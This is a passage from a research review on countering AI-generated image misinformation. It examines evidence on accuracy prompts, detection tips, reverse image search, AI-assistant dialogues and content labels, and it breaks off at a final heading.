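The bottom-left cell, photorealistic fakes about health or politics, matters most. If prompts work there, low stakes are probably the main obstacle to using them on harmless fakes such as AI-generated kittens. If they fail there, photorealism is at least part of the problem.

### Ordinary pictures in a feed

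People may not think accuracy is relevant to a picture of a kitten. Bhardwaj, Martel and Rand (2023), in *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, gave 1,524 Americans a simulated feed in which one third of the posts were news and two thirds were social posts the researchers had made from stock photographs. Half of the social posts were political. An accuracy prompt cut sharing of false news by 8.8% but did not significantly change how much people shared or liked the social posts.

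The researchers welcomed this result, since platforms would hesitate to use a prompt that made people share fewer holiday pictures. They point out that prompts rely on people recognising when accuracy is relevant. An AI-generated kitten looks much more like a social post than like news, so people may not consider accuracy relevant to it either. However, the social posts in this experiment were not meant to be true or false. The experiment shows that prompts don't reduce sharing of harmless posts, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to learning that some of them were fake.

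Marking the posts to which accuracy applies didn't solve the problem. A third group saw the prompt along with a purple border around news posts. They shared and liked more of both the true and the false news than the group that saw only the prompt, and engaged less with the social posts. The border seems to have drawn attention to the news without making people more careful about it. The unprompted group liked non-political social posts more than any other kind and shared them least, which fits the earlier point that people tend to like harmless posts rather than share them.

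### Does the argument for prompts carry over to images?

Applied to AI-generated images, the inattention theory behind prompts needs three premises:

- People scrolling past an AI image aren't thinking about whether it is real, and a prompt makes them do so.
- Once they think about it, they can usually tell.
- They would rather not share the image if it is fake.

The evidence for the first half of the attention premise is good. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that people look at a video differently when they are trying to work out whether it is fake. Whether the video was AI-generated had no significant effect on where they looked. So a fake's flaws don't automatically draw attention, and someone watching for pleasure is less likely to notice them. The Sora users who forgot that everything on the app was AI-generated are another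 example. Shen and colleagues report that one of them asked why the videos didn't say "Sora" on them, which suggests that this user wanted to know whether videos were AI-generated.

In a CNET survey reported in *Can You Identify AI Content?* (O'Rourke, 2026), 72% of American social media users said they take steps to determine whether images or videos are real. Most of them look for visual clues, such as odd shadows or distorted hands, and a quarter of all users search for the item elsewhere. Another quarter do nothing. These figures seem to count against indifference, but they don't show how often people check. Someone who examined one suspicious election video could truthfully say they take such steps and still scroll past many harmless fakes without checking them.

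The second half of the attention premise is doubtful, because a prompt about a headline may not make anyone think about a picture. A platform could ask about a picture instead, but nobody seems to have tested whether that works better.

The premise that people can spot fakes when they try holds for some fakes and fails for others. In several tests, people did little better than guessing on recent still images, but they may do better with video. In November 2025, Xue and colleagues showed 973 Americans 18 silent videos each, on everyday health, environmental and entertainment subjects. Half of the videos came from the AI generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants labelled 61.5% of the AI videos and 36.6% of the real ones as AI-generated. That is better than guessing, but even viewers who were prompted and tried their best would still accept about four in ten AI videos.

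In Guo and colleagues' experiment, people who first rated how realistic each image looked believed the false captions slightly less. This suggests that attention to a picture can help a little, but rating every picture demands much more of people than answering one question about a headline.

The premise that people care is the hardest to test, because their answers depend on what they imagine. Search Engine Journal's *Pew* reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by people. Respondents may well have been picturing fake news footage. Concern varies when the question distinguishes between kinds of content. Daily Tribune's *Transparency always wins* (2026) cites figures from Meltwater, a media monitoring company, showing that 53% accept AI-generated content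 in entertainment but only 21% in news. Meltwater has a commercial interest in the subject, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

How people treat content they believe is fake is better evidence. Xue and colleagues asked participants to judge each video and then say how likely they would be to send it to family or friends. On a seven-point scale, people were about half a point less willing to share videos they took to be AI-generated. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports the same pattern for still images. So most people are probably not wholly indifferent, even to everyday clips. The difference is modest, though, and average willingness to share was already low, at 2.44.

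The finding has two other weaknesses. Asking people to judge every video may have made its origin seem more important than it would in a feed, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. People may also avoid sharing AI videos for reasons unrelated to truth. Xue and colleagues cite research in which people valued content less when it carried an AI label, partly because it seemed to have taken less effort. A viewer who considers AI videos low-effort would share fewer of them even if nobody could be misled. Asking her "Was this made by AI?" would be more effective than asking "Is this accurate?"

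Incentives also affect how much people care about accuracy. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, describes research in which paying people to be accurate made them better at telling true headlines from false ones, mainly because they accepted more true headlines that conflicted with their politics. Some wrong answers therefore come from not trying. In the decision rule, payment raises the cost of a mistake, which a reminder doesn't do.

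An accuracy prompt works on an image only if all three premises hold at once for the same viewer. They are most likely to hold for an obvious fake about a subject the viewer takes seriously, and least likely for a polished picture of a kitten.

### What people write under emotional AI images

Comments on real posts also provide evidence about whether people care if an image is fake. Miskolczi's *The illusion of reality* examined 146 AI images from 12 public Facebook pages between March and May 2025, and 8,922 comments. The most common images showed old couples celebrating 50 or 60 years together. Others showed twins recreating a childhood photograph, poor or elderly people who would like company for a coffee, and workers whose birthday everyone had forgotten.

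Birthday wishes were the largest group of comments, at 1,980 (22%). Only 269 (3%) said the picture was fake or AI-generated. Another 167 mocked people who had fallen for it or joked about details such as potatoes that came out of the ground already washed.

An inability to spot fakes is a poor explanation for most of this. Miskolczi included only images that had at least two kinds of visible error, such as distorted hands or unreadable lettering, and that an online detector rated at least 60% likely to be AI-generated. The commenters could have found the flaws if they had looked. Miskolczi said in an interview that fairly crude images still got strong reactions if the story was moving enough (Dolan, 2026, *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*).

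Miskolczi attributes the reactions to mental shortcuts. People accept a picture that fits what they already believe about marriage or country life, their first emotional reaction distracts them from its errors, and hundreds of earlier congratulations make the scene seem real. This explanation is plausible, but Miskolczi inferred the shortcuts from the wording of comments and didn't measure them. Setionago (2026), in *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*, adds that it's impossible to tell from the comments how many people believed the images and how many were being ironic.

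People who recognise a fake may also scroll past without commenting, so silence about AI is weak evidence of belief, and the 3% probably understates how many noticed. Miskolczi also removed about a fifth of the comments as likely to come from bots, using signs such as stock phrases and sparse profiles. This may have excluded some real people, such as lonely users with few Facebook friends who routinely comment "Amazing work!"

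Still, the comments help distinguish indifference from inattention, because some make sense only if the person in the picture exists. Someone who wishes a forgotten farmer a happy birthday seems to care whether he is real, and would probably feel foolish or cheated on learning that he isn't. That commenter either believed the picture or never thought to question it. By contrast, "Amen" under a landscape that hides the face of Jesus can be sincere no matter how the picture was made. The 1,490 religious comments are therefore weak evidence of whether people believed the pictures were real, and the 720 attempts to start a conversation, such as "Have a nice day", are even weaker evidence.

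Miskolczi told Dolan that many people commented to connect with others or feel less alone. For them the picture may have been an excuse to talk, so learning that it was fake might not have bothered them. Robbins (2025), in *Cognitive psychologist explains why AI images fool so many people*, recalls a feed full of AI-generated tiny homes with staircases that led nowhere and sinks inside other sinks, while commenters admired the design. The commenters may have missed these flaws, or they may not have cared because they were enjoying a daydream.

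### An experiment that would settle the matter

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on accuracy prompts that varies stakes and format separately. Chen and colleagues varied the stakes of AI images, but they tested labels rather than accuracy prompts.

A good design would present the same claims in two formats. Some participants would see "Whale surfaces beside a ferry" as a plain headline, and others would see it as a photorealistic picture. The pictures would be real photographs for true claims and AI images for false ones. Researchers could vary the stakes by changing only the caption. For example, a picture of a dog on a flooded roof could have a caption inviting people to enjoy the rescue or one appealing for donations. Each combination would need perhaps 20 claims, so that one unusually believable claim didn't skew the result.

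Researchers would then randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would see no message, and the second would rate how funny an item was, to control for the effect of doing any task. The third would receive an accuracy prompt about an item in the same format as those that followed. The fourth would be told which items were fake. If the fourth group kept sharing the harmless fakes but stopped sharing the serious ones, indifference would be the best explanation. If it stopped sharing both while the prompted group kept sharing them, the explanation would be that people could not recognize the fakes or did not care enough to check. A fifth group, who only judged whether each item was real, would help distinguish between those two explanations.

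The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If people's average willingness to share false items, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a typical prompt effect of 0.032 would take about 2,800 people split between two groups. Detecting that the effect occurs for one kind of content but not another would take about 11,000 if each person saw only one kind. Showing everyone both kinds would reduce that number considerably, because each person's answers about harmless content could be compared with their answers about serious content. Even so, the experiment would need several times as many participants as the 525 who saw the dog and the baby.

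## Teaching people to inspect images and look things up

Accuracy prompts remind people to use knowledge they already have, but someone who can't recognise a fake needs new knowledge. Most research on teaching this knowledge has dealt with false text. Literacy tips give brief advice on recognising false content, such as checking who published a story. Prebunking warns people in advance about misleading techniques, such as wording meant to provoke anger, often by showing weakened examples in a short video or game. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) pooled 49 experiments on media literacy teaching with 81,155 participants. On average, the teaching improved people's ability to tell true from false information by 0.76 standard deviations and reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological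 Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 prebunking experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos made people better at separating reliable from unreliable news without making them more doubtful of all news.

A platform that showed its users a few tips would probably achieve less. Huang and colleagues found stronger effects from several sessions than from one, and among college students than among people recruited online. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) cites individual experiments on text in which tips had effects of only 0.08 to 0.20. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lessons about emotional manipulation carry over to a feed and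 found a small benefit.

Judging pictures also takes a different skill from judging headlines. A reader can compare a false headline with what she knows about the world and the publisher, but a picture of a kitten in a basket contradicts nothing she knows and uses none of the tricks that prebunking warns about. If anything gives it away, it is a detail in the image, and she has to know where to look. People rarely search for such details systematically. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel describe earlier work in which only 2% of participants thought to use a method such as carefully zooming in, although doing so helped them find edits.

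### Five short lessons

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel tested which kind of lesson teaches this skill best. They recruited 1,200 Americans, analysed the answers of 1,112, and randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of five lessons:

- **Written tips:** five hints, one for each kind of giveaway in Kamali and colleagues' list (anatomy, style, objects, physics and social implausibility).
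- **Illustrated tips:** the same hints, each with an AI image that showed the error. In one image, a man's reflection holds his toothbrush in the wrong hand.
- **A game:** the same hints and images, with 30 seconds to click on each error and ten points for finding it.
- **Feedback:** ten images to judge as real or fake, with the right answer after each one and no hints.
- **An explanation:** a paragraph about how image generators learn from millions of pictures.

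Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated and five real, on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". The images included portraits, everyday activities and possible disinformation, and half of the AI images had gone viral. Two weeks later, 764 people came back and judged 15 different images.

| Group | Fakes caught | Real photos called fake | Fakes caught two weeks later |
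|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61.3% | 16.0% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 17.0% | 68.1% |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 20.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 61.5% |
| Feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Explanation | 64.5% | 16.0% | 64.0% |

Written tips raised the share of fakes caught by 7.5 percentage points, and illustrated tips raised it by 13. The other three lessons, an explanation of how generators learn, ten rounds of feedback and a game, produced no significant gain. The explanation doesn't show people where the errors are, and ten rounds of feedback may be too few to work them out. The game's weak result is more surprising because the game used the same hints and pictures as the illustrated tips. Players knew that every picture contained an error and had to find it against the clock, which may have left them little time to absorb the hint.

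No group did significantly better than the control group after two weeks. The illustrated-tips group still caught about five percentage points more fakes, but only about 130 people remained in each group, too few to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. Geissler and colleagues then ran a second, preregistered study with the same lessons and analysed 561 people. Illustrated tips raised the share of fakes caught from 68.5% to 81.1%. Two weeks later, the share was 77.5% in that group and 68.9% in the control group, a significant difference. Illustrated tips therefore probably help people catch more fakes for at least two weeks.

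The effect on sharing was less consistent. In the first study, people who saw illustrated tips were willing to share 6.3% of the fakes they had recognised, compared with 14.7% in the control group. The second study did not find this reduction.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Tips can also make people doubt real photographs. Geissler and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether their data were precise enough to rule out a difference larger than five percentage points. The result was "undecided" for every lesson in the first study. With illustrated tips, the data were compatible with anything from a one-point gain in accuracy on real photographs to a nine-point loss. The researchers conclude that their lessons did not increase scepticism, but an undecided test doesn't rule out harm. The estimates are imprecise because each person judged only five real photographs per session.

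Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out a signal among distractions, separates an improvement in judgment from a rise in suspicion. It does the same job as the simple subtraction in the Mara and Tom example, but handles percentages near 0 or 100 better. It has two formulas:

d′ = z(fakes caught) − z(real photos called fake)

c = −½ × [z(fakes caught) + z(real photos called fake)]

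The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who says "fake" equally often for real and fake images, and it rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The other measure, c, is her lean, which is positive if she tends to say "real" and negative if she tends to say "fake".

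| | Control | Illustrated tips |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 61.3% | 74.3% |
| z of that share | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Real photos called fake | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| z of that share | −0.99 | −0.84 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Lean towards "real", c | 0.35 | 0.09 |

The tips improved people's judgment, but they reduced the lean towards "real" far more. If sensitivity had risen to 1.49 and the lean had stayed at 0.35, people would have caught about 65% of the fakes and called about 14% of the real photographs fake. So only about four of the 13 extra points came from better judgment, and the other nine from greater readiness to say "fake". That readiness helped in a test where two thirds of the images were fake, but it would cause more mistakes in a feed of mostly real pictures.

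Written tips gave most of the same gain in sensitivity (d′ of about 1.44) with a smaller change in lean (c of about 0.23). These figures are approximate because they come from group averages, and d′ calculated for each person would differ somewhat.

Illustrated tips did better in the second study, and the game did worse. The tips raised d′ from about 1.45 to 1.84, and people who saw them called almost the same share of real photographs fake as the control group did (16.9% against 16.7%). The game also raised the share of fakes caught, from 68.5% to 77.7%, but players called 25.2% of real photographs fake. Their d′ was 1.43, no better than the control group's, so they had only become more suspicious, like Mara after her warning.

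### Specific tips and general tips

Platforms have mostly offered general advice about false information rather than advice about AI images. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu tested both kinds of advice on 1,012 Americans in three groups. One group read three specific tips: look for strange details such as extra fingers, look for garbled lettering, and be suspicious of a sharp foreground against a blurry background. Another read three general tips adapted from Facebook's: be sceptical, notice how information makes you feel, and check whether images are authentic. Each set included pictures and was just under 200 words long. The third group read no tips.

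Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how much they believed each of the 40 headlines from Guo, Zhong and Hu's earlier experiment, where only the false headlines had AI images.

| | No tips | General tips | Specific tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in false headlines | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Average belief in true headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Difference | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Median d′ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

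General tips lowered belief in true and false headlines by almost the same amount, so they made people more doubtful but not noticeably better at telling the two apart. Specific tips did make people better at this, but they also lowered belief in true headlines by 0.50 points, compared with 0.73 points for false ones. About two thirds of the drop for false headlines was therefore general doubt.

The researchers predicted that specific tips would reduce belief in true headlines less than general tips would, since a viewer who looks for errors in a real photograph shouldn't find many. The results don't support this. The third tip may be one reason, because many portrait photographers also aim for a sharp subject against a blurry background.

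The advantage of specific over general tips is also modest. The two groups' belief in false headlines didn't differ significantly in the planned test (p = 0.069), but it did in a later analysis that allowed for differences between people and between headlines. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu also cite a deepfake experiment in which specific and general tips worked equally well.

The specific tips probably worked partly by making people look longer. People who read the tips typically spent 12.3 seconds on each headline, compared with 10.3 seconds for people without tips. Those who remembered the tips better were also better at telling true from false, though people with good memories may be better at such tasks anyway.

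### Half an hour with an expert

A longer lesson could give people more examples and teach them what ordinary flaws in real photographs look like. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested such a lesson on 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute remote session with an expert, and then judged 40 more. The session covered 50 AI images and seven real ones, including photographs with compression and focus problems that viewers might mistake for signs of AI. The expert also warned the analysts against relying on any single clue.

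Before the training, the analysts got 72% right, about the same as the public had on images from the same collection. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report that training raised overall accuracy by 9 points, with a gain of 14.2 points on real photographs and 4 points on AI images, the latter not statistically significant. This would be surprising, because earlier training had tended to do the opposite. In one experiment they describe, lessons on AI-generated faces raised detection by nearly 20 points but cut accuracy on real faces by 5 points.

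However, those estimates don't measure the effect of training. The experiment had two sets of images. One group of analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. Accuracy on real photographs fell by 4 points in the first group and rose by 10 in the second, and the reported gain is the gap between those two changes. But both groups had the same training. The gap mostly shows that set A was easier. The better comparison is between people who judged the same set before and after training, and the published regression figures allow it:

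| | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI images, set B | 77% | 84% |

Training therefore seems to have raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on real photographs, 8 on AI images, and 5 or 6 overall, so most of the improvement came from catching fakes. A separate analysis in the same paper, which averages over the two orders, fits these figures. It found that the analysts' ability to tell real photographs from AI images (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), with a small, non-significant shift towards calling images AI-generated.

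The analysts' written reasons also became more specific. Before the training, typical comments were "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, one analyst wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". But the analysts averaged 27 seconds per image, and judging images is part of their job. Few people would spend that long on a picture of a kitten. The analysts were also not tested again later, so the improvement may have faded.

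### Practice with feedback

Feedback did not help Geissler and colleagues' participants, but it worked well in a study by Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*. The researchers showed 268 people 16 real photographs and 16 that people had edited by hand, all from a Reddit forum for Photoshop contests. A control group with no help judged an average of 18.0 of the 32 correctly. A second group learned after each answer whether it was correct and averaged 22.1. A third group also received a short lesson on the kind of editing involved and scored about the same, at 22.3.

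Two differences could explain why feedback worked here but not for Geissler and colleagues. Participants received it throughout the test rather than in ten practice rounds beforehand, and the images came from one contest forum, so they may share a style that people can learn quickly. The improvement was already significant over the first four images, which is very little time to learn a visual skill. Part of the effect may therefore have come from people trying harder once they knew their answers were being marked. The study didn't test whether any of the improvement lasted.

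Geissler and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people received feedback on their judgments of 128 AI-generated and real faces. Participants' accuracy improved but stayed close to chance. Practice can't help much if an image contains few visible errors. The photographs in the Reddit study contained human edits, so that study provides little evidence about images with no obvious errors.

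### How long the tips stay useful

People forget tips, and the tips also become outdated. Tips about hands and lettering describe weaknesses of particular generators, and developers are fixing those weaknesses. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu warn that specific tips may quickly become obsolete, and note that some generators could already produce readable text. The illustrated tips in Geissler and colleagues' study used images from DALL-E 3, and the analysts studied images from 2024 generators. Participants in other tests have been worse at recognising AI-generated images from newer models, so the same tips would probably help less today.

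An outdated tip may mislead people. In Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu's experiment, about half of the AI images had at least one of the features in the tips. If a viewer thinks that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and that real photographs never have these features, then finding none lowers the chance that the picture is fake from 50% to 33%. If generators improved until only 5% of fakes had these features, the same search would lower the chance only to 49%. Someone who still found normal hands reassuring would trust many fakes more than she should.

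Geissler and colleagues argue that their lessons will stay relevant because careful looking and reasoning about context don't depend on any one generator. They add that many people who spread disinformation use cheap models because perfect realism isn't necessary. This second argument fits low-stakes content, where crude images often do well. But if someone would notice a staircase leading nowhere just by looking, a reason to look would help her more than a lesson. The lessons matter most for fakes that survive a casual look, and as generators improve, it becomes harder to teach people to spot those fakes.

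Advice to look for scenes that make no sense, such as swimsuits at a funeral, should stay useful longer than advice to count fingers. It relies on the viewer's knowledge of the world rather than on the generator's defects, and a user can still ask for an implausible scene after the generator has learned to draw five fingers. However, this advice can lead people to doubt real images, since real life is sometimes implausible, and it doesn't help them recognize AI-generated images of ordinary scenes, such as a kitchen.

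Tips for still images may not help with video. Geissler and colleagues warn that people who have learned clues for spotting AI-generated images may feel falsely secure about other media or misapply the clues there. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu cite studies in which reading about the characteristics of deepfakes didn't help people detect them.

### Looking outside the picture

Viewers can avoid the problem of disappearing errors by checking where a picture came from. A reverse image search finds other places online where the picture appears. It works well for a real photograph with a false caption, because it can find the original with its true date and place.

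Reverse image search works less well for a newly generated image. The search may find no earlier copy, but the same would be true of a real photograph that a neighbour had just taken of her cat. An empty result is therefore weak evidence either way. Searches are more useful for pictures that have already spread, because they may turn up a fact-check or the account that first posted them.

Geissler and colleagues acknowledge that tools such as reverse image search can be effective, but consider them too demanding for everyday use because people must repeat the search for every suspicious image. Their test deliberately excluded searching, and at the end they asked participants whether they had looked up any of the images. This makes sense for measuring visual skill, but the scores don't show how well people would do with a search engine.

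Teaching people to search faster probably wouldn't make it worthwhile to check harmless pictures. In the earlier example, Ana would have to finish her search in about three seconds for the kitten picture to be worth checking.

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Professional fact-checkers work this way, and it suits content that makes a checkable claim. A traveller who saw Weldborough's hot springs on a tour website could, for instance, have called the local pub and learned that they didn't exist. The method is less useful for a picture of a kitten, which gives the viewer much less to look up. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) notes that people often need explicit instruction to judge how credible a source is.

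Searching online to evaluate a false story can also make people more likely to believe it, according to a 2024 study by Aslett and others that Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues cite. A plausible reason is that searching for a false story's wording finds pages that repeat it. AI-generated travel articles could cause the same problem, because several websites that copy one another look like independent confirmation. Good teaching would therefore have to cover which results to trust as well as how to search.

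### Asking an AI assistant

An AI assistant can do the searching and inspecting for the viewer. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, had 80 people judge news headlines with pictures and then discuss each one with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but was back to about 60% when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards.

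The same group then ran a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), in which 67 people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged four headlines with pictures (two real and two fake), discussed them with the assistant for up to nine exchanges, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. Accuracy was about 21 points higher after the conversations than before. When participants' first answer was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

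Participants' unaided judgments did not improve. Before any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, not a significant difference. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of this decline came from fakes that participants mistook for real. Some participants nevertheless said the assistant had taught them to recognise false information.

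The researchers think that people came to depend on the assistant, but the study can't establish this because it had no group that did the same task without AI. People may instead have grown tired or bored. The final analysis included only 67 of the 105 people recruited, and each session used only a few items per person. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the conversations taught no lasting skill than that they made people worse at the task.

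A lasting skill matters less if people will have the assistant when they need it and it is almost always right, as a calculator is. But these experiments made the assistant look more reliable than it was. GPT-4o misclassified six of the 55 items originally selected for the longer study, and the researchers removed all six, so participants never had to decide whether to trust a wrong answer. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

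The assistant's success also seems to have depended heavily on looking things up. In a small trial before the experiments, the version of the assistant the researchers chose was right every time when it could see the picture and search Google for the headline. With the headline search but no picture, it was right about 79% of the time. With the picture but no search, it was right 43% of the time, partly because it sometimes declined to answer. A news picture comes with names, places and events that a search can confirm. With an uncaptioned picture of a kitten, the assistant has to judge the image alone, which it did much less accurately in the trial.

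An assistant might teach people more by asking guiding questions than by giving answers. In an exploratory analysis of the longer study, people judged fakes better on their own afterwards when the assistant had asked such questions (a correlation of 0.29). During the conversations, the questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy. The researchers didn't assign people to different styles of conversation, so the questions may not have caused either pattern. An experiment could compare an assistant that asks where the light in a picture comes from with one that says the picture is fake.

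## Labels, warnings and crowd notes on AI images

Viewers who use lessons, searches or AI assistants must each check an image or video themselves, whereas a platform, fact-checker or fellow user can check it once and label it for everyone. Even Ana, who wouldn't spend half a minute checking a kitten video, can read a label at a glance.

### Two questions

Platforms and researchers use four main kinds of label:

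- **Process labels** describe how someone made the content, for example "AI-generated".
- **Harm labels** warn that content may mislead.
- **Fact-check labels** report that independent fact-checkers have found a claim false.
- **Crowd notes** are short explanations that other users add to a post. X calls them Community Notes, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace fact-checking in the United States with a similar system.

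Process labels mark images made with AI, while fact-check labels mark false claims. Suppose a river floods a town, and a resident who has no photograph posts an AI image of a flooded street, with a caption truthfully saying that the river burst its banks. A week later, someone posts a real photograph of a flood from ten years ago and falsely says that the river has burst its banks again. If the labels were accurate, the first post would get only a process label and the second only a fact-check label.

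Crowd notes can address either how an image was made or whether its claims are true. An uncaptioned kitten picture contains no claim to fact-check, so for much low-stakes content the only useful label is a process label, which describes how the content was made.

### Labels on headlines

Tests on text headlines give a baseline for the effect of fact-check labels. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines each, laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they would be to share it. A "False" label lowered the ratings by 9.33 percentage points. In Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments, accuracy prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 3 points, so the label seems considerably stronger,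 though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of headlines by only 2.66 points, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. In a second experiment, the label made no difference to people who were told it meant that AI had only polished the wording or written a first draft. It lowered ratings among people who got no explanation and among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Many people apparently take "AI-generated" to mean that no human checked the text, which would be a reason to doubt it.

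### Labels on misleading AI images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One showed Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest that never happened that way. Some saw the post without a label, and others with a small banner under the image. They first said how likely they would be to share or like the post. After some unrelated tasks, they rated how much they believed its claim.

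On average, the labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, so about 60% of people who saw no label believed the claim more than the average person who saw one. The labels reduced willingness to share by less (0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations), even though participants answered that question right after seeing the label.

The table shows how much belief fell with some of the labels. The 0.23 and 0.21 in the right-hand column are derived from the published estimates, which don't report these two effects directly.

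| Label | Belief, first experiment | Belief, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" (process) | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 | |
| "False" (fact-check) | −0.23 | |
| "Misleading" (harm) | | −0.21 |
| "AI-generated" and "Misleading" together | | −0.34 |

All of the labels made people believe the claim less, including process labels, which mentioned only how the image was made. This was reasonable for these posts, since the image was the main evidence for the claim. Combining a process label with a harm label had a larger effect than either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of their separate effects.

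The labels differed more in their effect on sharing. The "AI-generated" label alone lowered willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI lowered it by an average of about 0.19. All the labels had the same size and position, so the gap is hard to explain by people not noticing the banner. People seem to mind sharing something manipulated or false more than something made by AI. Differences between labels were smaller in the second experiment, and many of the effects on sharing were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

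Wittenberg and colleagues' label experiments are better evidence than Xue and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to share videos they took to be AI-generated, because Wittenberg and colleagues assigned the labels at random. People in the video study decided for themselves which videos were AI-generated, and may have called the ones they disliked fake. But every image in the label experiments was misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that platforms often label all the AI images they detect, and call for tests on content that isn't misleading.

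### Platforms, fact-checkers and other users

People may trust a correction more or less depending on who makes it. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested this on a representative sample of 1,018 Dutch people. Each saw one of ten false posts with an AI image. Five posts exaggerated the effects of climate change, for example by showing the Frisian Islands under water, and five were hostile to immigration. One group saw the post without a label. The other three saw it with a label from an AI system, fact-checkers or other users, the last in the style of a community note.

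All three labels gave the same message, that the photo was made with AI and that the post was misleading. The experiment therefore compared the sources of the labels, and did not compare process labels with harm labels. Participants rated the image's credibility and their belief in the claim from 1 to 7.

| | No label | AI system | Fact-checkers | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the image | 3.72 | 3.50 | 3.46 | 3.33 |
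| Belief in the claim | 3.07 | 2.84 | 2.76 | 2.69 |

The researchers found no significant difference between the four groups, including the group without a label, on either measure (p = 0.069 and p = 0.14). Their conclusion that labels had little effect overall may be too pessimistic, because a test for any difference among four groups has trouble detecting a small effect that three of them share. If the groups were about equal in size, comparing everyone who saw a label with everyone who didn't gives a p-value of about 0.02 for credibility and 0.03 for belief. The drop in belief would be about 0.16 standard deviations, a little less than Wittenberg and colleagues found. This is an after-the-fact calculation, but it suggests that the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions.

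Of the labels tested, community notes reduced belief in the immigration posts the most. Average belief was 3.31 without a label and 2.56 with a note, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. No other difference between groups was significant. The notes lowered the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who might have been expected to like the false posts, and among people who distrusted fact-checkers. Both groups may prefer a correction from fellow users to one from an institution.

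But the notes didn't do significantly better than the other two labels on immigration, and none of the labels made a significant difference on climate change. Each group had around 130 people per topic, so the difference between topics could be partly chance. Participants also had to look at the post for at least 12 seconds, which is much longer than most people spend on a post in a feed. The study didn't measure sharing.

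Crowd notes depend on somebody thinking a post is worth correcting, and few people would bother to write one for a harmless-looking image, such as a kitten. But the notes do sometimes identify AI content that the poster hasn't disclosed. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% of the community notes in a five-year sample from X mentioned AI, while only 1% of the posts they were attached to mentioned it in their captions.

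### Misplaced trust in unlabelled images

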